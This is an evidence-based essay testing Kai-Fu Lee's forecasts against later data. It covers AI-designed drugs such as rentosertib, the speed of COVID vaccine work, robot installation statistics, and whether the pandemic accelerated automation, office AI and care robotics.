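Insilico also tried using AI to choose the target for its lung drug, rentosertib, which makes the drug a better test of Lee's forecast than the COVID molecules. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for unknown reasons. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and older drugs slow the scarring without reversing it. Insilico's software ranked proteins by their links to scarring and ageing and identified TNIK, an enzyme few lung researchers had studied, as a candidate. A second program designed molecules to block it.

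In February 2021, months before the book came out, Fortune (2021) reported that Insilico had gone from an initial idea to nearly starting human trials in under 18 months, a process that commonly takes more than four years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* (2026) gives the cost as about $150,000 but warns that the company supplied both the time and cost figures. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that a subsequent phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough to continue.

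In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine (2025) reported that this rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* (2026) puts the smallest difference that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres.

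But only 18 people took the highest dose and 17 took the placebo. According to the paper in Nature Medicine, the true average change was plausibly between 11 and 186 millilitres on the drug and between minus 116 and plus 76 on the placebo, ranges that overlap. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said that the groups were small and that larger studies had to confirm the findings. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) reports that some patients also had liver problems or diarrhoea.

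Pamrevlumab, an antibody developed without AI for the same disease, is a discouraging precedent. It slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 2 trial of 103 patients but failed in phase 3 in 2023.

Rentosertib is now at that stage. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase 3 trial in July, in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and in September the company reported the first dose. Results can't arrive before late 2027 and will probably take longer, since the hospitals still have to recruit the other patients. By then the project will be at least eight years old, and AI design took only the first year and a half. Lee expects quick progress because trials will stay the same, but those trials also limit how quick the progress can be.

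The same limit applies to the rare-disease forecast. Rentosertib fits the forecast in one respect, because the US Food and Drug Administration classed it as a drug for a rare disease in 2023. Saving a few million dollars on design helps a small company get started. But a year-long phase 3 trial usually costs tens of millions, and the rarer the disease, the harder it is to find enough patients.

### How many have made it?

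No regulator has yet approved a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI, as Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, acknowledges in the BBC's *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases*. Totals for earlier stages depend on what counts as an AI drug. Bio.News' *How does AI drug discovery really work?* cites two dozen or more AI-designed drugs in or entering trials around 2024, while Jayatunga and colleagues, who also counted vaccines and old drugs with new uses, found 67 in trials at the end of 2023. Insilico alone had nominated 31 candidates by July 2026, and 13 of them had clearance for human trials.

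The drug closest to market may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in two phase 3 trials in 2025. The software company Schrödinger helped to design it, largely by simulating the physics of how molecules bind and partly with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable. It fits Koller's argument, because its target, the enzyme TYK2, was well known and another company already had an approved drug against it.

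Several others have failed:

- Exscientia's drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, billed in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, went no further than phase 1.
- BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than a placebo at relieving itching and inflammation in 2023.
- Recursion dropped its drug for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025, after early hints of benefit faded.

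This record is ordinary for young drug companies. It doesn't rule out a forecast for 2041, but it shows no sign so far that AI has made drugs more likely to work.

### Vaccines

Codeluppi describes Chen's Shanghai as a place where new COVID variants are part of everyday life and AI automatically formulates a treatment for each patient. Lee was more cautious, saying in 2020 only that researchers were already using AI in the hunt for a vaccine. When Gardels asked a year later whether AI would speed up vaccines for COVID-like pandemics, Lee answered that this was "possible but less likely". He said there was too little data to learn from, because the SARS outbreak of 2002 had been small and the Spanish flu was too long ago. According to getAbstract, the book attributes the record speed of the COVID vaccines largely to government money, but says AI should speed up later ones.

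The development of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine supports his view. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome was published. They could work that quickly because researchers had spent years studying MERS, another coronavirus, and had found that changing two amino acids holds its spike protein in the shape that antibodies most need to recognise. The first volunteer got a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Testing and manufacturing took eleven months, and better software could have saved very little of that time.

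Vaccine updates for new variants come closer to the story. Makers of mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for the spike protein, only need to swap in the new variant's sequence. In the summer of 2022, American regulators asked for a version against the latest Omicron strains and authorised it two months later. Most of the time saved came from their decision to rely on tests in mice and human data from an earlier update, without waiting for a new trial of whether the vaccine prevented illness.

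AI has since contributed to vaccine design. Thadani and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, used virus sequences collected before 2020 to predict which mutations would help the coronavirus evade antibodies, and many of the mutations that later spread were high on their list. This weakens Lee's argument about data, since records of related viruses were useful even without records of COVID itself. Researchers at Baidu built a program that redesigns a vaccine's mRNA to last longer, and in mice one of its COVID designs produced up to 128 times as many antibodies as a standard version. In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID vaccine built on a particle that Baker's laboratory had designed by computer, although few people received it.

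The closest thing to Chen's made-to-order treatment is a cancer vaccine. Moderna and Merck sequence a patient's tumour, an algorithm picks up to 34 of its mutations, and Moderna takes weeks to make an mRNA vaccine that trains the immune system to attack cells carrying them. In a trial of 157 people who had had melanoma surgery, those who got the vaccine with a standard immunotherapy drug were about half as likely to relapse or die over five years as those who got the drug alone.

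Government funding, which the book credits for the speed of vaccine development in 2020, has become less certain. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. If another pandemic comes soon, scientists will probably have a vaccine design within days again, but they may wait longer for trials and factories.

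## Robots, and whether the pandemic sped up automation

Lee's boldest claim about COVID is that it sped up the automation of work in general. In the book, he and Chen call the pandemic "an automation-accelerating event", which getAbstract quotes. The phrase echoes David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. In 2020, Lee quoted Autor calling the pandemic and the economic crisis "an automation-forcing event".

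Lee accepts that the shift to automation began before COVID, but he claims that the pandemic led machines to take over work sooner than they otherwise would have. To support that claim, the evidence has to show that firms' use of robots has grown more since 2019 than it would have under the earlier trend.

### Lee's reasoning

Lee made the fullest argument that the pandemic would speed up automation in a June 2020 essay for The Economist (Lee, 2020). He wrote that any job that involves meeting people is dangerous in a pandemic, and that robots suit dangerous jobs. He argued that the recession would also encourage automation, because firms tend to automate when they need to cut costs and the technology is maturing. Firms that successfully replace an employee with a robot are unlikely to go back, he wrote, since robots don't fall ill, strike or ask for danger money. Lee expected China to lead,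 partly because its labour costs had risen tenfold in 20 years.

His last premise was about office work. Staff working from home did everything online, so their tasks became data, and in the full text on his Caixin blog he called it "a small step to have machines take over completely". He thought automation would affect office jobs more than manual ones in the short term, because a robot doing manual work needs good mechanics, perception and fine motor control all at once. Sales of robotic process automation, software that carries out routine office tasks, were already booming.

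At the end of the year, Lee (2020), in *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*, repeated an estimate from his 2018 book that AI and automation would be able to do 40 to 50 percent of jobs by 2033. He did not bring the date forward. This is consistent with the claim that the pandemic sped up automation, because that claim is about deployment, and a pandemic can change how many firms use a machine without changing what the machine can do.

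### What became of his examples

Lee wrote that the online retailer JD.com planned to open 1,000 automated restaurants across China in 2020. JD had announced that target in 2018, when it opened its first robot restaurant in Tianjin, so the pandemic can't have prompted it. The chain never came near that size. In 2025 JD tried again, aiming for 10,000 takeaway kitchens where machines do the stir-frying.

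Lee's firm had invested in Zhuiyi Technology, which made call-centre software. Lee reported that the software handled 350,000 calls a day for a Chinese bank's credit card department, the same number as 1,200 human staff. That is about 290 calls per person per day, or one every 100 seconds in an eight-hour shift, so most of the calls must have been short and simple. Software like this therefore replaced only the easiest part of human work.

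Lee described a fleet of robots at Huoshenshan Hospital in Wuhan and a disinfecting vehicle made by the Shanghai company Keenon. Disinfecting robots lost much of their purpose because the virus spreads mainly through the air. In April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that touching a contaminated surface carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection. Keenon is now better known for robots that carry dishes in restaurants.

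Delivery robots have lasted better. During Lee's quarantine in Beijing, a squat wheeled robot brought his parcels and food from reception. It called the lift by radio, drove to his door and rang his phone. Many Chinese hotels now have one. Streets have been harder for these robots, and Amazon and FedEx both gave up on their pavement models in 2022. The food-delivery firm Meituan, whose self-driving vehicles Lee mentioned, had made about five million deliveries with them by the end of 2024, fewer than its human couriers make in a day. Driverless parcel vans began to spread quickly in China only in 2025, after they became much cheaper.

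Some of Lee's other examples removed contact without replacing the worker. Couriers for Meituan's "zero contact" service left meals at a drop-off point. WeChat's restaurant system let customers order and pay by phone, but a person could still bring the food. Video calls let office workers meet remotely. A firm worried about infection can often choose one of these cheaper options, which weakens the link between Lee's first premise and automation.

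Firms also go back to using people more often than Lee expected. Walmart dropped its shelf-scanning robots in November 2020, during the pandemic. It had so many staff walking the aisles to collect online orders that they could check the shelves as they went. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company was hiring people for the job again.

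### Counting factory robots

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts the robots that factories install each year. A straight line through its counts for 2015 to 2019, extended to 2025, gives a rough idea of how many robots factories would have installed without COVID.

World totals for 2016 to 2020 come from *World Robotics 2022* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2022). *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives regional counts for 2015 and totals for 2022 to 2024, and *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (IFR, 2026) covers the latest year. Several Chinese figures are estimates based on growth rates in *World Robotics 2023 Report* (IFR, 2023) and elsewhere.

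| New factory robots (thousands) | World | World, 2015–2019 trend | China | China, 2015–2019 trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 250 | | 69 | |
| 2016 | 304 | | 95 | |
| 2017 | 400 | | 157 | |
| 2018 | 423 | | 154 | |
| 2019 | 391 | | 148 | |
| 2020 | 394 | 474 | 176 | 190 |
| 2021 | 526 | 514 | 276 | 211 |
| 2022 | 553 | 554 | 290 | 233 |
| 2023 | 541 | 594 | 276 | 255 |
| 2024 | 542 | 634 | 295 | 277 |
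| 2025 | just over 600 | 674 | 354 | 298 |

Robot installation did not speed up worldwide. It returned to the trend in 2021 and 2022 and then fell below it. Outside China, factories installed about 245,000 robots in 2025, almost exactly as many as in 2019. American factories installed almost 38,500, fewer than in 2018.

China looks more like Lee's forecast. From 2021 to 2025, its factories installed about 17 percent more robots than the straight-line trend predicts. But this result depends on the kind of trend used. Chinese installations grew by about 21 percent a year between 2015 and 2019, and at that pace they would have reached about 465,000 in 2025, far above the actual figure. Installations in 2023 were twelve times their 2011 level, according to Our World in Data's *China's adoption of industrial robots has surged over the past decade*. Much of that rise came before COVID.

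Even the Chinese surge is weak evidence for the acceleration claim. A welding robot in a car plant doesn't reduce contact with customers, although it may reduce crowding on the production line. Demand for the goods that robots make also rose. Müller (2023), in *Executive Summary World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots*, says that demand for consumer electronics "skyrocketed" during the pandemic, while carmakers were investing in the switch from combustion engines. He adds that the trade conflict between China and the United States had held back the electronics industry in 2018 and 2019. Those two weak years lower the trend line, which makes the later growth look larger.

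The pandemic probably did increase robot sales this way, because people stuck at home bought laptops and factories needed machines to build them. But this is different from the effect Lee described, and it doesn't explain why robot installations in China's car industry rose 38 percent in 2025. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago.

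Service robots, which work outside factories, are closer to what Lee had in mind. In 2021 sales of professional service robots grew 37 percent, and sales of hospitality robots, which include those that greet and guide visitors, grew 85 percent. In 2024 sales of hospitality robots fell 11 percent, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, while sales of cleaning robots rose 34 percent. Robots that replace front-desk staff sold well while people feared infection, and then firms went back to buying robots that save labour.

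Sales of professional service robots rose another 24 percent in 2025, to almost 250,000, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Almost half of them move goods. The federation warns against comparing totals from different years because it surveys a different set of suppliers each time, so these figures can't show a trend the way the factory figures do.

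### What economists expected and found

Research from before COVID supports Lee's premise about recessions. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, studied American job advertisements after the 2008 financial crisis. Employers in the cities hit hardest by the crisis asked for more skills and invested more in computers, and they kept doing so after the economy recovered.

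The evidence from earlier epidemics is less clear. In *Pandemics and Automation*, Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) of the International Monetary Fund found that countries adopted more robots after outbreaks such as SARS, especially when the outbreak was severe and caused a downturn. But Gene Kindberg-Hanlon, a World Bank economist, said in *Technology-led gains fuel a bullish outlook*, a May 2021 Bloomberg article on BusinessLIVE, that SARS and Ebola had done lasting damage to productivity growth, largely because businesses cut investment.

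Most forecasts in that article supported Lee's view. In a survey by the robot maker ABB, 85 percent of businesses said COVID had been a game changer for them. North American robot orders in the last quarter of 2020 were 64 percent higher than a year earlier. The McKinsey Global Institute thought new technology and new ways of working could add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and Western Europe until 2024, more than doubling the earlier rate.

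Automation did not bring a surge in productivity after the pandemic began. According to the European Central Bank, output per hour rose by about 1 percent in the euro area and 7 percent in the United States between late 2019 and mid-2024. The American increase works out to about 1.5 percent a year, close to the pace before the pandemic. North American robot orders fell by about 30 percent in 2023. Businesses that told surveys they planned to automate evidently meant it, but many either postponed the investment or got little from it.

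Autor's own prediction was wrong. In *The Nature of Work after the COVID Crisis* (2020), he and Elisabeth Reynolds feared that firms would learn to manage with fewer people and that there would be too few low-paid jobs. By 2022, American restaurants and shops couldn't find enough workers. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that competition for workers raised low wages fast enough to undo a substantial part of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. A shortage of workers also gives firms a reason to automate, perhaps a better one than fear of infection, but it is nearly the opposite of Lee's picture, in which firms short of money cut jobs.

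The most durable change was remote work. Americans worked about 7 percent of their paid days at home in 2019 and still work more than a quarter of them there. Inventors responded to the demand, and Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova (2021) found that the share of new American patent applications for technology to support working from home more than doubled between January and September 2020. The pandemic clearly accelerated digitisation, but remote work is not automation, because people still do the work.

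### Office work after ChatGPT

Lee was right that automation would affect office work before most manual work, but the main cause was language models. The boom in robotic process automation that he pointed to had faded by the time they took off. At UiPath, the best-known supplier, annual recurring revenue grew by 65 percent in the year to January 2021 but only 14 percent in the year to January 2025. Such software follows fixed rules, so it can copy an invoice number from one form to another but struggles with a letter its rules don't cover.

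Language models can read the letter. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in the first months of the pandemic, too early for COVID to have influenced it much. If remote work had been the decisive cause, office employment should have started to shift in 2020 or 2021. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that the shift began in late 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, then fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs.

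Rising interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of that fall, since both hit technology firms at the same time. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no clear disruption from AI yet. Whether or not AI caused the fall, its timing is weak evidence that the pandemic sped up automation. COVID may have helped indirectly, because firms that had moved their documents and meetings online could start using language models more easily. It probably brought some office automation forward by a year or two, while language models changed how much of the work software can do.

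### Robots in care

Robots have spread fastest in structured environments, predictable spaces such as hospital corridors and apartment blocks. A delivery robot there scans its surroundings with lasers, compares the scan with a stored map to locate itself, and plans a route. The floors are flat and the lifts can take radio commands. If someone steps in front of the robot, it can stop and wait, which only delays the delivery.

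Helping a patient out of bed is much harder. The robot has to judge the weight and balance of a moving body, feel when its grip starts to slip, and correct within a fraction of a second. Stopping halfway may be the most dangerous thing it can do. Training data is also scarce, because the internet has plenty of text and video but almost no records of how hard to hold an elderly person's arm. According to a summary of the book on the site Principus, Lee judged human-level touch, manipulation and coordination "too difficult to perfect in twenty years", though he thought AI might automate some surgery.

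Suppliers sold 8,400 surgical robots in 2025, 57 percent more than in 2024. These sales don't necessarily contradict him, because a surgeon at a console controls every movement of nearly all these robots. The machine steadies the surgeon's hand and works through small cuts. The gain for patients can be modest. Catto and colleagues (2022) compared robotic and open surgery to remove the bladder in 338 patients. Over the next 90 days, the typical patient spent 82 days alive and out of hospital after robotic surgery, compared with 80 after open surgery.

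Robots have begun to perform surgery on their own in the laboratory. In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University trained a robot on videos of surgeons at work. The robot then clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders, taken from dead pigs, without human help. It succeeded every time and corrected its own mistakes, although it was slower than a surgeon. Robots are still far from doing this on living patients, who bleed and breathe. But surgery may be easier to automate than nursing, because the patient lies still, the instruments are standard, and every operation leaves a video from which a machine can learn.

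The evidence from nursing homes is mixed. Eggleston and colleagues (2021) surveyed Japanese homes and found that those with robots employed more care workers and had less trouble keeping them, possibly because machines that lift or monitor residents make the job less exhausting. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a home where staff tried three robots. Moving, cleaning and supervising the robots added to the staff's work, and they soon stopped using them.

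Drones have an easier task, because the air between two fixed landing points is about as structured as a corridor. On 5 August 2026 a drone network for medical samples began operating in Qingpu, on the western edge of Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Public Well-being* (2026) calls it the city's first regular district-wide service of this kind. It shortens the wait for laboratory results, but it doesn't yet deliver medicine to patients' homes, which Lee imagined for 2035. COVID also had little to do with it. The American company Zipline has flown blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016, and Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) found that its drones cut the amount of blood that expired unused by 67 percent.

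Lee's doubt about dexterity looks less justified than it did in 2021. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. General language models can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

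Few such robots are at work yet. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, and the robotics federation says that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. Humanoids could well handle the laundry and meal trays in a care home by 2041. Lifting residents demands far greater reliability, because a 96 percent success rate, which a car factory can tolerate when a robot drops a part, would mean one failed lift in every 25.
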